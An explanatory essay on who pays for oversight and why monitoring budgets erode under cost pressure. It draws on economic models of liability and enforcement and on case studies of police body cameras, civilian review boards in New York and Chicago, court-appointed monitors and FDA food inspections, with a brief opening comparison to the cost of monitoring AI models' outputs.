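# Who pays for oversight, and whether monitoring budgets survive cost pressure

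## Why monitoring is easy to cut, and the ways it is paid for

Police forces, slaughterhouses, banks and AI companies can all do serious harm, and most of them are subject to some system for catching it early. Monitoring means checking what a person, firm or AI system does, continuously or repeatedly, so that someone can find harm and stop it. Oversight is monitoring plus the power to act on the findings. For example, a police body camera is used for monitoring, while a board that can watch the footage and discipline the officer provides oversight. Both cost money every year, and most of their benefit comes from preventing harm.

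The coverage rate is the share of activity that someone checks, such as the share of transactions that a bank screens or the share of food plants that inspectors visit on time. Monitoring overhead is the cost of monitoring divided by the cost of the activity. A bank that spends $2m checking payments that cost $100m to process has an overhead of 2%. A low overhead can mean that checks are cheap or that hardly any take place, so the figure means little without the coverage rate.

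The same ratios apply to AI, where the activity is computing. After training a model at great expense, a company runs it for users on specialised chips, and pays for the chips and the electricity. The computing power used to run a model, rather than train it, is called inference compute, and its cost grows with the number of requests and the length of the text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought also uses inference compute, and it can show a monitor what the model is about to do. One common way to monitor is to run a classifier, a model that labels text or activity as acceptable or suspicious, on the requests, the answers or the chain of thought. The classifier uses inference compute too. If an answer costs one cent to produce and a tenth of a cent to check, monitoring adds a 10% overhead to every answer.

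### Why these budgets are exposed

In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) borrows Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". Keeping things from going wrong takes constant work, but a day when nothing goes wrong looks the same whether people did that work or were lucky. One of Reason's examples is Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 under the losses of a trader in Singapore. Shortly before the collapse, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the Singapore office's accounts. The group treasurer later admitted there was no excuse for not putting the books first, "but there was always something else more pressing".

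Reason's remedy is to collect data on incidents and near misses and to check the system's condition regularly. This is sensible, but it requires more monitoring, and an organisation that cuts its monitoring also loses much of the information that would show the cut to be a mistake.

Governments face a similar problem with voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid disaster relief, but on average it gained none for spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or firefighter training. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all. They suggest several reasons for the voters' response,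 including that nobody can see how bad the flood would have been without the spending, and that the benefit may arrive years after the politician who funded it has left office.

Does this mean that voters don't care about prevention? Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that it does not, because election returns cannot reveal what voters want if voters never hear about the spending. In their own national surveys a large majority of Americans favoured more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less money for relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and his co-authors suspect that prevention gets too little publicity and that officials underestimate how much the public wants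 it. If they are right, publicity could protect a prevention budget, which would be hopeless if voters were simply indifferent. Either way, the politician who pays for prevention now tends to get little for it. (Flood defences are not inspections, so all of this carries over to oversight only by analogy.)

The harm from missing oversight also tends to come late and to fall on other people. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a worker whose lung cancer might come from workplace conditions, medical X-rays or natural causes. Some harms surface only after many years, and others are spread so thinly that no single victim would find it worth suing.

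Finally, dropping a check causes no immediate disruption. A factory that stops paying its safety auditor, unlike one that stops paying for electricity, can make the same goods the next day, slightly more cheaply. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) drew on court reports from several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. He concluded that the organisations had drifted towards an accident under pressure to save money, and that the disasters were not coincidences of unrelated errors. At Zeebrugge, different people made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and crew working patterns at different times, each trying to run one part of the operation efficiently. Whether a given saving was safe depended on which other safeguards were still in place, and none of the people deciding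 could see that. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, but its builders started from Rasmussen's account, so the result shows mainly that the account is coherent.

### Four ways a budget fails

Abolition is the easiest failure to notice, because when a legislature closes an inspectorate or a company ends a monitoring programme, somebody usually has to announce it, and opponents can then object. If the programme continues with less money, anyone who reads the accounts can see the cut. Skipped checks are harder to spot and show up only in the coverage rate, because the budget may look intact while posts stay vacant, inspectors don't turn up or alerts go unread.

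The remaining failure is a flat budget under growing volume, as at TD Bank, which held its compliance spending down while its business grew. Here nobody has to decide anything. The accounts show the same figure every year, and a manager can truthfully say that there have been no cuts. Suppose that a firm starts by checking everything, that its volume grows by 30% a year, and that both the budget and the cost of one check stay the same. The firm can then afford the same 100 checks each year:

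| Year | Volume of activity | Checks the budget buys | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 130 | 100 | 77% |
| 2 | 169 | 100 | 59% |
| 3 | 220 | 100 | 46% |
| 4 | 286 | 100 | 35% |
| 5 | 371 | 100 | 27% |

After *t* years the coverage rate is 1 / 1.3^*t*. By year five, the unchecked activity is about 2.7 times the firm's original volume. To keep checking everything, the firm would have to raise the budget by 30% a year or cut the cost of each check by about 23% a year. Budget growth of 10% a year would look generous in most organisations, but coverage would still fall to about 43% by year five.

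A firm that checks the riskiest 27% of its activity will catch more than one that checks 27% at random, so the coverage rate is only a partial measure of how well monitoring works. A flat budget also does no damage if better tools lower the unit cost fast enough, but someone has to show that this has happened, because it can't be inferred from the budget figure alone.

### What the firm loses and what everyone loses

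A small model makes the incentive explicit. Let *s* be the yearly cost of a monitoring programme, and *p* the yearly chance of a harm that the programme would prevent. Let *L* be the loss that the firm itself would bear, and *H* the whole harm to everybody, the firm included. A firm that looks only at its own money skips the monitoring when

*s* > *p* × *L*.

Society loses by this when

*s* < *p* × *H*.

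Suppose a monitoring programme costs $10m a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the firm $200m and do $2bn of harm in total. Without the programme, the firm's expected loss is 2% of $200m, or $4m a year, so skipping it leaves the firm $6m a year better off on average. Society's expected loss is 2% of $2bn, or $40m a year, which exceeds the $10m saved by $30m. The same conflict arises for any programme that removes this risk and costs between $4m and $40m a year. The $10m programme would save the firm money on average only if the firm's own loss from a disaster, *L*, exceeded $500m.

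The firm may not learn otherwise from experience. If the risk of a disaster is 2% a year, the firm has about a 90% chance of going five years without one. By then it has saved $50m, and its managers' record looks good.

*L* can be far below *H* because a firm may never be sued and can't pay more than it owns. In Shavell's model, a firm weighs the cost of taking care against the chance of an accident, multiplied by the chance that anyone sues, multiplied by the harm or the firm's total assets, whichever is smaller. A firm with $400m of assets and an even chance of being sued has an *L* of $200m, whether the harm is $400m or $2bn. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100m of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may then spend too little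 on making it safe. If the law makes a party pay for any accident it causes, whether or not it was careless, a party with few enough assets takes no care at all.

Insurance closes only part of this gap. In the $30,000 example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the buyer would never have had to pay, so a party with few assets may sensibly go without. If it does buy cover, an insurer that can observe how careful it is will tie the premium to its precautions, but if the insurer can't, the party may become less careful than before. Insurance therefore works best where the insurer does some monitoring, which someone also has to pay for.

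The model's *L* should include fines and lost customers as well as damages, and a firm with a valuable reputation may monitor more than its legal liability alone would justify. But a firm can't lose more than it is worth, and that limit matters most for the largest harms.

Harsher punishment also raises *L*. George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, notes that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters roughly as much as a certain fine of $100. Raising a fine looks cheaper than hiring inspectors, but raising it beyond the firm's assets adds no deterrence. Stigler adds that very heavy penalties for small offences remove the reason to stop at small ones. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000.

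The last option is direct regulation, which requires a firm to meet a set standard of care before it may operate. Shavell gives an example in which the harm parties could cause ranged from $10,000 to $100,000. When each party had $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone did better than a uniform standard, because the parties knew their own risks and the regulator knew only the average. When each had $60,000 of assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the standard did better. In the first case, it was best to use both and require $70 of spending on care, instead of the $86 that would have been right under regulation alone.

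Regulation is harder to budget for than liability because a regulator has to check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts deal with liability only after harm has occurred. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that should decide between the two: administrative cost, who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, and whether anyone would sue. The activities where liability is weakest therefore need a standing budget for checks, and that budget has few visible results in a year when little goes wrong.

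### When a cut is right

Monitoring should be cut when it costs more than the expected harm it prevents, that is, when *s* is greater than *p* × *H*. In the example above, a programme that cost $50m a year to prevent $40m of expected harm should be cut, however serious the disaster it guards against.

The test applies to each part of a programme as well as to the whole. A check that lowers the yearly chance of the $2bn disaster from 2% to 0.5% is worth $30m a year. A second check that lowers it further, to 0.4%, is worth $2m a year, so if it costs $5m the firm should drop it and keep the first. Stigler's general rule is to keep spending on enforcement until another dollar would do more good elsewhere. Complete enforcement is almost never worth the money. He would also count the burden that enforcement places on the people subject to it, including innocent people. Agencies tend to leave this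 burden out.

Applying the rule is harder. Stigler's example is the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, which reported that in fiscal 1966 its work on fur and textile labels included inspecting 12,625 plants and settling 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. That is about $100 a plant, or $6,000 a case. These figures can't show whether the spending was too high or too low, because they don't measure how much mislabelling the inspections prevented. Usually the cost of monitoring is known to the dollar, while *p* and *H* are estimates that anyone can dispute. Frightening stories can therefore keep a weak programme funded, and a good programme can lose its funding because nobody can prove that it works.

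### Who pays

Money for oversight comes by a handful of routes, and each leaves a different person in a position to squeeze it.

| Route | Who pays | Who can squeeze it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseen organisation's own budget | The organisation, from its general funds | Its managers, whenever they need savings |
| Appropriation: money a legislature grants a public body, usually one year at a time | Taxpayers | The legislature, at each renewal |
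| Levy: a compulsory fee on an industry that pays for its oversight | The firms in the industry | Whoever sets the fee, and firms that lobby over it |
| Auditee pays: the audited organisation chooses and pays its auditor | The audited organisation | The organisation, by hiring a cheaper or more lenient auditor |
| Budget floor: oversight must receive at least a set amount, or a set share of another budget | Whoever funds the oversight already | Lawmakers or managers who repeal the rule or ignore it |
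| Condition of operating: the activity must stop if the check does not take place | The firm or the taxpayer | Lawmakers who loosen the rule |

A budget floor and a condition of operating are rules rather than sources of money, so either can be combined with any of the other ways to pay for monitoring. For example, American meat plants may not slaughter animals for sale without government inspection, and taxpayers fund most of it.

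Making monitoring a condition of operating changes the firm's financial incentive. In the example above, the firm gained $6m a year by skipping its monitoring. If skipping it also shut the firm down for long enough to lose more than $6m in profit, monitoring would become the cheaper choice, and this loss would be immediate and certain, while the disaster was distant and unlikely. A budget floor can address a different problem, which is that coverage falls as activity grows. If the floor is a share of a budget that grows with the activity, the money for checks grows too, and coverage need not fall as it does in the table of volumes. A levy on each transaction or each animal has the same effect. A floor fixed in dollars prevents a cut, but coverage at a firm growing at 30% a year would still fall to 27% after five years.

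## Policing: body cameras that were dropped and review boards with a guaranteed share

Police body cameras cost more to run than to buy. Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2015 that the police in Duluth, Minnesota, paid less than $5,000 for 84 cameras and their charging bays, then agreed to pay about $78,000 over three years for licences and data storage. That is $26,000 a year, or roughly $310 a camera, a monitoring overhead of about 0.14% of Duluth's $19.1m police budget. New Orleans planned to buy 350 cameras and budgeted $1.2m over five years, mostly for storage.

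### Departments that gave up their cameras

Small forces struggled to pay even sums like these. East Dundee, a village of 3,000 people near Chicago, ordered cameras for its 17 officers at $20,000 a year, including storage. The chief who ordered them retired before anyone had recorded an incident, and in February 2018 his successor, George Carpenter, persuaded the village board to cancel. Cameras "are wonderful for winning public trust", Carpenter said. "But it's expensive." Kindy (2019), in *Some police departments dump bodycam programs amid high costs*, found similar decisions elsewhere. Arlington County, Virginia, did not expand its pilot after finding that a full programme would cost about $300,000 a year. The five-officer force in Wahoo, Nebraska, stopped using cameras when a new state law on storage raised its annual bill to $15,000, or $3,000 an officer.

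Between 2015 and early 2019 the Justice Department awarded 339 grants, worth nearly $70m, to help police forces start camera programmes. The grants covered the first purchase of equipment but not storage, because the department wanted programmes to become "self-sustaining". A town could therefore get its cameras largely at federal expense and then have to pay for storage itself every year.

State laws then made it more expensive to keep video. The police in Clarksville, Indiana, had used cameras since 2012, kept video for 30 days, and spent $5,000 to $10,000 a year on storage and maintenance. In 2016 Indiana required every agency with cameras to keep its video for at least 190 days. Clarksville's chief estimated that complying would cost $50,000 to $100,000 in the first year and withdrew the cameras just before the law took effect, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why two police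 departments stopped using body cameras*. Neighbouring Jeffersonville shelved its 70 officers' cameras for the same reason.

The video a department stores levels off at the amount recorded each day times the number of days it must be kept, so going from 30 days to 190 multiplies storage by 6.3. The chief's estimate rose tenfold because he also expected to buy servers, and possibly new cameras and software, and to train someone to run it all. He expected later years to cost less, though still a lot.

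In Berlin, Connecticut, 42 police officers shared a handful of cameras. Their chief, Paul Fitzgerald, ended the programme in January 2016, when the state began to require that footage be stored for 90 days, instead of the 60 Berlin had been following, and for four years if it might serve as evidence. Besides objecting to the storage rules, Fitzgerald told the *Hartford Courant* that he had neither the equipment nor the staff to find footage requested by the public and blur the faces of children and bystanders, according to Police Magazine's *New Connecticut Law Prompts Agency to End Voluntary Use of Body-Worn Cameras* (2016).

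The storage rule applied only to departments that used cameras, though legislators in these states presumably wanted better monitoring. Nothing obliged the police in Clarksville and Berlin to use cameras, so getting rid of them was the cheapest lawful way to comply. If the state had required officers to have cameras on patrol, the same rule would have led to an argument about money but probably wouldn't have ended the programme. New Jersey came closer to this. It required a camera on the officer or in the car for traffic stops, at least in newly acquired vehicles, and charged convicted drunk drivers an extra $25 to help pay for it.

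Other public bodies also paid for the cameras, often without being asked. Prosecutors have to watch the footage before a trial. In Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, this added $2.5m in staff costs, nearly 8% of the prosecutors' budget. A working group in Virginia estimated that the state's prosecutors needed one more employee for every 75 cameras, at a total of about $6.4m a year. Police storage bills therefore understate what the monitoring costs, and if a legislature funds only the police, other agencies will not have enough money for their share of the work.

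### A real limit, or a cover

Nobody keeps a count of abandoned body camera programmes. They were certainly the exception, since about half of the country's 18,000 police agencies had some kind of camera programme by early 2019, up from about a third in 2016. But the departments that dropped their cameras were mostly small, which matters because nearly 1,300 of the 1,800 departments that had reported a fatal shooting since 2015 had 50 officers or fewer.

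Axon, the camera manufacturer, said that every client that had cancelled a contract cited cost. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union accepted that the costs could be daunting, but worried that some departments might use them "as a cover" for avoiding scrutiny. Some police officers disliked the cameras for reasons unrelated to money. In Boston, no officer volunteered for a pilot of 100 cameras, and the union went to court to stop it.

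The reported facts fit one reading in Clarksville and the other in East Dundee. A tenfold cost increase in the middle of a budget year is a real problem for a town of 20,000 people, and Clarksville's chief later looked for ways to share equipment with Jeffersonville, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had wanted to get rid of the cameras. In East Dundee, the price hadn't changed when a new chief, Carpenter, dropped the cameras. This doesn't show that Carpenter wanted to avoid scrutiny, but the two chiefs' disagreement over whether $20,000 was affordable shows that an optional check can depend on one person's priorities.

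Part of the cost was also avoidable. Brandon del Pozo, then police chief of Burlington, Vermont, compared the business to selling razors cheaply and profiting on the blades. He notes in *There is no such thing as a free body camera* (2017) that camera companies rented storage wholesale at about three cents a gigabyte and resold it to the police within a single monthly price that hid the markup. He proposed making bidders quote for storage separately. Departments that cancelled because of the price may have been unable to afford what they were quoted, without realizing that the price could have been lower.

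### Whether cameras change what officers do

Cancelling body cameras is a sensible saving if they have no effect, and the largest trial of individual officers suggests they have none. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock describe it in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They worked with the police in Washington, DC, as the city introduced cameras in 2015 and 2016. They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear a camera and 1,035 to go without, and followed both groups for at least seven months. Officers largely complied with their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without.

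Officers with cameras had 74 more recorded uses of force per 1,000 officers a year than officers without, with a standard error of 87. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more, which is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a modest harm. Officers with cameras also received 57 more public complaints per 1,000 officers, but the standard error was 41, so this difference could easily be due to chance too. Cameras had no clear effect on arrests or court outcomes either.

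One objection is that officers with and without cameras responded together to about a third of calls. If everybody behaves better near a camera, the two groups will look alike even though the cameras work. Yokum and colleagues tested for this by comparing each group before and after the cameras arrived, and found no change in either. They also considered whether bystanders' phones were already having the same effect, but the cameras made no difference at night, when fewer people are filming.

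Later research is slightly more favourable. *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* (Williams, Weil and colleagues, 2021) added two large studies to a 2020 Campbell Collaboration review, which had found that cameras can reduce complaints but that their effect on force was very uncertain. One new study was a New York trial that assigned cameras to whole precincts, which reduces the mixing that affected the Washington trial. The other compared more than two thousand departments as they adopted cameras at different times. In the pooled results, complaints fell by 16.9% and use of force by 9.6%, but the fall in force could be chance (p = 0.152). *De-escalation technology* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues), a field experiment in Brazil, did find that cameras reduced force, handcuffing and arrests, most of all in incidents that looked minor at the outset.

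On these figures, Williams and colleagues estimate that cameras return $4.95 in benefits for every dollar they cost. Most of that value comes from less use of force, which is also the effect they are least sure of. They argue that spending decisions should rest on the best estimate, not on statistical significance. That is reasonable, but the true ratio could be far from 4.95. They add that departments willing to join a trial may be the ones most determined to make cameras work, so others might gain less. The Cato Institute's *Are police worn body cameras useful* reports that police groups in several cities have asked for extra pay to wear cameras, a cost the estimate leaves out.

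Up to a quarter of the benefit goes to government budgets, or as much as $1.24 for each dollar spent. At that rate, cameras might pay for themselves even if only the savings to government are counted. For East Dundee, the average ratio would mean about $99,000 of benefit for $20,000 a year, with at most $25,000 returning across all public budgets. A village that paid the whole bill and received only part of that $25,000 could lose money on a programme that was well worth having for its residents.

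A body camera's value also depends on someone using the footage. The activist M Adams told the council in Madison, Wisconsin, which turned down a $104,000 pilot in 2018, that "a call for transparency is not the same thing as accountability". In New York, footage appears to have helped the Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the police. In the cases it fully investigated in 2025, the board left only 16% of allegations undecided, the lowest share on record, and it gave body cameras much of the credit.

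The dispute has since reached federal immigration agents. In October 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, ordered agents in the immigration operation there to wear and switch on cameras if they had them. In February 2026, after federal agents shot two people dead in Minneapolis, Kristi Noem, as Secretary of Homeland Security, announced that all her department's officers in the field there would get cameras, and that officers in the rest of the country would get them as funding became available. Local police chiefs had often bought cameras the same way, in response to a crisis and without settling how to cover the later costs.

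### New York: a floor tied to the number of officers

A mayor cannot drop a civilian review board as quietly as a camera programme, but the board's budget can still be cut. Its investigators are on the public payroll, and the politicians who set its budget also need to stay on good terms with the police. New York and Chicago both tried to address this by guaranteeing their boards a minimum budget.

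New York's board has civilian investigators and 15 appointed members. It can recommend discipline and, in serious cases, prosecute an officer at an internal trial, but the police commissioner makes the final decision. In November 2019 voters approved a change to the city charter that guaranteed the board a minimum number of staff. Starting in fiscal year 2021, the budget had to fund posts equal to at least 0.65% of the police department's budgeted uniformed officers, or about one post for every 154 officers.

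The charter also lets the mayor go below the floor if he explains in writing to the council and the board that the cut is fiscally necessary, and that it is either part of a plan to reduce overall spending or a result of unforeseen financial circumstances. These conditions cover nearly every situation in which a mayor would want to cut, but he must give a reason publicly and in his own name.

The city postponed the staffing floor before it had ever applied. In January 2020 the mayor's preliminary budget included 17 new posts to meet it, which would have brought the board to 236. By April, with the pandemic under way, he had dropped all 17 to save $1.1m. O'Brien (2020), in *Last November Voters Approved an Increase in Civilian Complaint Review Board Staffing*, recorded that the city had put the increase off to 2022, a year in which it expected a budget gap of nearly $6bn, too large for the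 posts to make a visible difference.

The money came later. By early 2022 the budget paid for 265 posts at the board, against 35,030 uniformed officers, which was more than the required minimum of 228. But only 196 of the posts were filled, leaving about 26% vacant, compared with 1% of uniformed police posts. The New York City Independent Budget Office calculated in *Funding for Staff at City's Police Review Agency Meets Mandated Level* (2022) that the board actually had one employee for every 177 officers, below the ratio in the charter. In the same budget, the mayor's savings programme abolished three vacant posts at the board and no uniformed police posts.

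Cases slowed down. Investigations that ended in a finding against an officer took 586 days on average in the second half of 2021, compared with 255 three years earlier and a target of 140. The board blamed mainly Covid restrictions but acknowledged that vacancies contributed. The delay mattered because the city normally has 18 months from an incident to start disciplinary proceedings, so a slow enough investigation protects the officer as surely as no investigation at all. (The state had suspended the deadline for part of 2020, which saved some of these cases.)

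A larger weakness is that the floor is tied to the number of officers, which hardly changes, while the board's work has grown. Since 2019 the board has gained the power to investigate false statements, racial profiling and sexual misconduct, and to open cases without a complaint. Its executive director, Jonathan Darche, told a council hearing in March 2025 that the link to headcount could have worked before the board took on these duties, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Proposal to set CCRB budget as a percentage of NYPD budget* (2025).

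In January 2024 the board began closing certain kinds of complaint without investigation because it lacked investigators. The Civilian Complaint Review Board (2026) told the council that it closed about 1,390 complaints this way in 2025, a quarter of the 5,617 it received that year. Yet the city was meeting the charter's staffing rule, with 267 budgeted posts at the board for some 35,000 officers, about 40 more than required.

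The board's budget rose from $22.4m in the preliminary budget for 2024, according to the New York City Council's *Civilian Complaint Review Board* (2023), to about $29m in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the board asked for $65.1m and 500 staff. A sceptical council member might point out that $29m is about $14,000 for each of the 2,070 complaints the board fully investigated in 2025, although the money also pays for trials and public outreach. Some of the delay also has little to do with money. Finished cases waited an average of 156 days for board members to review them, and four of the 15 seats were empty. Filling those seats should come before paying for a larger staff to send board members more cases.

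Opponents had warned from the start that a formula was a bad way to budget. The Police Benevolent Association, the city's largest police union, sued in January 2020 to have the floor struck out, and its *Verified Article 78 & Declaratory Judgment Petition* collects objections from others with less at stake. The mayor's budget office feared that fixed budgets would limit a mayor's options in a recession. The Citizens Budget Commission, a nonprofit that monitors city spending, had argued years earlier that guaranteed money is more likely to shield officials from political accountability than to make them independent. It also cited California, where voters had earmarked about two-thirds of the general fund, so cuts in a bad year fell heavily on welfare, parks and other unprotected programs.

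The California example is a good argument against many funding floors, but a weaker one against a single floor that costs a few million dollars in a budget of more than $100bn. The accountability argument is harder to dismiss, because a watchdog with guaranteed funding has less need to show that it uses the money well. But that argument depends on the people who set the budget wanting the watchdog to succeed, and the floor exists because they may not.

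The floor was still in the charter in June 2025, when staff of the New York City Council Charter Revision Commission (2025) recommended tying it to police personnel costs instead of headcount, so that the board's money would also rise with police pay. Under the present rule, hiring more officers would raise the floor only slightly. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's 2026 proposal to add 580 officers, at a cost of $70m, would have raised it by fewer than four posts. He withdrew the plan and kept the force at 35,000 (City & State NY, 2026). That October he announced reforms intended partly to increase the board's staff, according to *Mamdani orders NYPD to review use-of-force practices, increase transparency* (Donaldson, 2026).

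Hiring more investigators would not remove the police commissioner's veto. In 2025 the commissioner, Jessica Tisch, refused to dismiss a lieutenant whom an internal trial had found guilty of killing a man during a traffic stop, in a case the board had investigated and brought. *Mayor Mamdani taps veteran Black leader to head NYPD watchdog* (Kim and Max, 2026) lists this among the reasons critics call the board toothless.

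### Chicago: one per cent, and who does the sums

Chicago's Civilian Office of Police Accountability investigates shootings, excessive force and other serious allegations. Under the Municipal Code of Chicago, the funds available for its expenses must equal at least 1% of the police department's yearly appropriation, excluding grants. On paper, this minimum is stricter than New York's. A sister body that works on police policy has a minimum of 0.22%, set in the same way.

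For 2026 the mayor proposed $15.8m for the office. One per cent of the police budget was about $20.3m. The city nevertheless declared that it had met the floor, and BGA Policy's *Departmental budgets fall short of mandatory minimums for city oversight agencies* (2025), by the research arm of a Chicago watchdog group, explains how. Chicago pays for its employees' pensions and benefits out of a central fund and not out of each department's budget. When the budget office checks the floor, it estimates the oversight office's share of that fund and adds it to the office's budget. It does not add the police department's pensions and benefits to the police budget, although these are far larger. The result depends on which costs one counts:

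| Pensions and benefits counted for | Is the 2026 floor met? |
|---|---|
| Neither body | No, short by $4.5m |
| The oversight office only (the city's method) | Yes |
| Both bodies | No, short by $7.2m |

The budget office argues that pensions count toward the floor because the law refers to appropriations "available to pay for the expenses" of the oversight office, and pensions are an expense. BGA Policy replies that this reading would also make the city's whole pension contribution of roughly $2.6bn available, so any budget would meet the floor. With pensions and benefits left out on both sides of the comparison, the oversight office's funding fell short by an average of $2.5m a year from 2018, or $20.4m in all by 2025.

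Chicago's inspector general, who looks for waste and corruption across city government, also has a guaranteed minimum budget. To meet it, the budget office has also counted "indirect costs", including about $340,000 a year from the public library system. When asked what the inspector general had received in return, budget staff said they weren't familiar with that level of detail.

The floor also does not count police spending above budget. Chicago budgeted $100m a year for police overtime and spent $283m on it in 2023 and $238m in 2024. The department's total overspending from 2023 to 2025 was $520.5m, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Police Department Overspent Its Budget By $520.5M From 2023-2025* (2026). If the floor had been one per cent of actual spending instead of appropriations, the oversight office would have gained $5.2m over those three years.

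The floor may still have helped. The office's budget grew by an average of 1.9% a year from 2018, slightly faster than inflation, and was never cut deeply. But BGA Policy's *Civilian Office of Police Accountability* (2025) puts average growth across the whole city budget at 10.7% a year, though federal pandemic aid inflated that figure. The office also had trouble filling posts, with 17.6% vacant in 2025 compared with 11.2% across the city.

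Annette Guzman, the city's budget director, told the researchers that "budget floors are not a good budget mechanism", because department heads protected by them don't have to economise. Her position is fair, and close to the objections in New York. But her office drafts the budget, works out what the floor requires and decides whether the budget has met it. An official who thinks floors are a bad idea will tend to read an ambiguous one narrowly. Chicago could have avoided much of the dispute if the ordinance had said which costs count on each side and given the calculation to somebody else.

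### Monitors whom a court appoints

Judges also oversee some American police forces through consent decrees. A consent decree is a court-enforced agreement, usually between a city and the federal or state government, in which the city promises to reform its police. The court appoints a monitor, often a lawyer with a team of policing experts, who checks progress and reports to the judge. The city pays the monitor's fees, which for a large city typically come to between one and three million dollars a year. The reforms themselves cost much more.

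The city can't dismiss a strict monitor or cut the fee without the judge's agreement, which limits the usual conflict of interest when an auditor is paid by the party it audits. Critics worry instead that monitors gain from finding more to do, because their fees stop when the city complies with the decree and their own reports largely determine when that is. Oakland, California, signed its agreement in 2003 and was still under court supervision in 2025. In 2021, Attorney General Merrick Garland responded to the criticism by calling for caps on monitors' fees in new federal decrees and for a hearing after five years on whether to end each decree.

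It is hard to tell from outside whether a long engagement reflects the monitor's interest or the city's slowness. Chicago has been under a decree since 2019, and by June 2025 it was in full compliance with only about 22% of the paragraphs. The city has sometimes hindered its own progress. Its proposed police budget for 2025 would have abolished more than 450 vacant posts, including over 350 civilian posts that the city's own police commission considered critical to the reforms. The city council reversed most of the cuts after the monitor and the Illinois attorney general objected, according to the Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability's *Report on the Proposed Chicago Police Department Budget for 2026* (2025). The commission had also objected, so the reversal can't be credited to the monitor alone. But a monitor who reports to a judge can present an obscure staffing cut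 as a breach of a court order, while the commission can only comment and recommend.

The protection lasts only while somebody is willing to enforce the agreement. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to abandon the agreements the previous administration had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville, which no judge had yet approved. It argued that they would have meant years of federal micromanagement and expensive monitors. Minneapolis remained under a separate state agreement with its own evaluator. Chicago's decree also stayed in place, because it is with the Illinois attorney general.

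## Food safety: inspections that are missed and inspections that cannot be skipped

Two federal agencies inspect most American food under different rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers nearly 80% of the food supply, including fruit, vegetables, dairy products and most seafood. It has been behind on its inspections for years, and a plant can keep producing when its inspection is overdue. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers meat and poultry, and the plants it oversees can't operate without an inspector. When budget cuts threatened the meat inspectors in 2013, Congress found the money within three weeks.

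### Overdue inspections at the FDA

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires the FDA to inspect high-risk plants at least once every three years and other plants at least once every five. A plant may count as high-risk because of what it makes, such as infant formula, or because an earlier inspection found violations. In *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA had missed these targets every year from fiscal 2018 to 2023. According to the report, the FDA averaged 8,353 domestic and 917 foreign inspections a year over that period. It was responsible for about 75,000 domestic plants and 125,000 foreign ones.

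In fiscal 2019 the FDA missed inspections at about 7% of the high-risk plants that were due for one. It missed 40% in 2020 and 49% in 2021, when it also missed nearly 74% of the other plants. The actual shortfall was larger, because the FDA counts a visit as an inspection even if the investigator finds the plant closed. Such visits made up nearly a third of the domestic total, leaving roughly 5,600 completed inspections a year.

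FDA officials blamed the missed inspections on a 35-day government shutdown in fiscal 2019 and then the pandemic. The FDA added each missed plant to the next year's list, so the backlog grew. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the FDA's parent department, tested how much the pandemic explained by allowing an extra year for the five-year inspections of lower-risk plants. This reduced the share missed from 34% to 21%, so the pandemic accounts for only part of the problem (HHS OIG, *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*, 2025). The FDA missed 26% of the high-risk plants that operated throughout 2021 to 2023.

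Staffing explains more of the missed inspections. In July 2024 the FDA had 432 food investigators, 90% of its staffing ceiling. Nearly a quarter of them were already eligible to retire, and a new investigator takes about two years to train. Outbreaks also pull investigators away from routine work.

HHS OIG found that between 2017 and 2023, spending on domestic food inspections fell from $166m to $156m, while the number of plants rose by more than 5,000. The FDA and state inspectors working under contract reached 12,595 plants in 2017 and 10,151 in 2023, a drop from 18% of plants to 13.5%.

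To meet its deadlines, the FDA would have to inspect about 18,000 domestic plants a year. At the 2023 average of roughly $15,400 a plant, that would cost about $120m more than it spent. The FDA gave GAO separate unit costs of $28,600 for a high-risk plant and $14,900 for any other, which put the gap at about $160m. Either gap is around 2% of the FDA's total budget, but at least 10% of what it spends on food.

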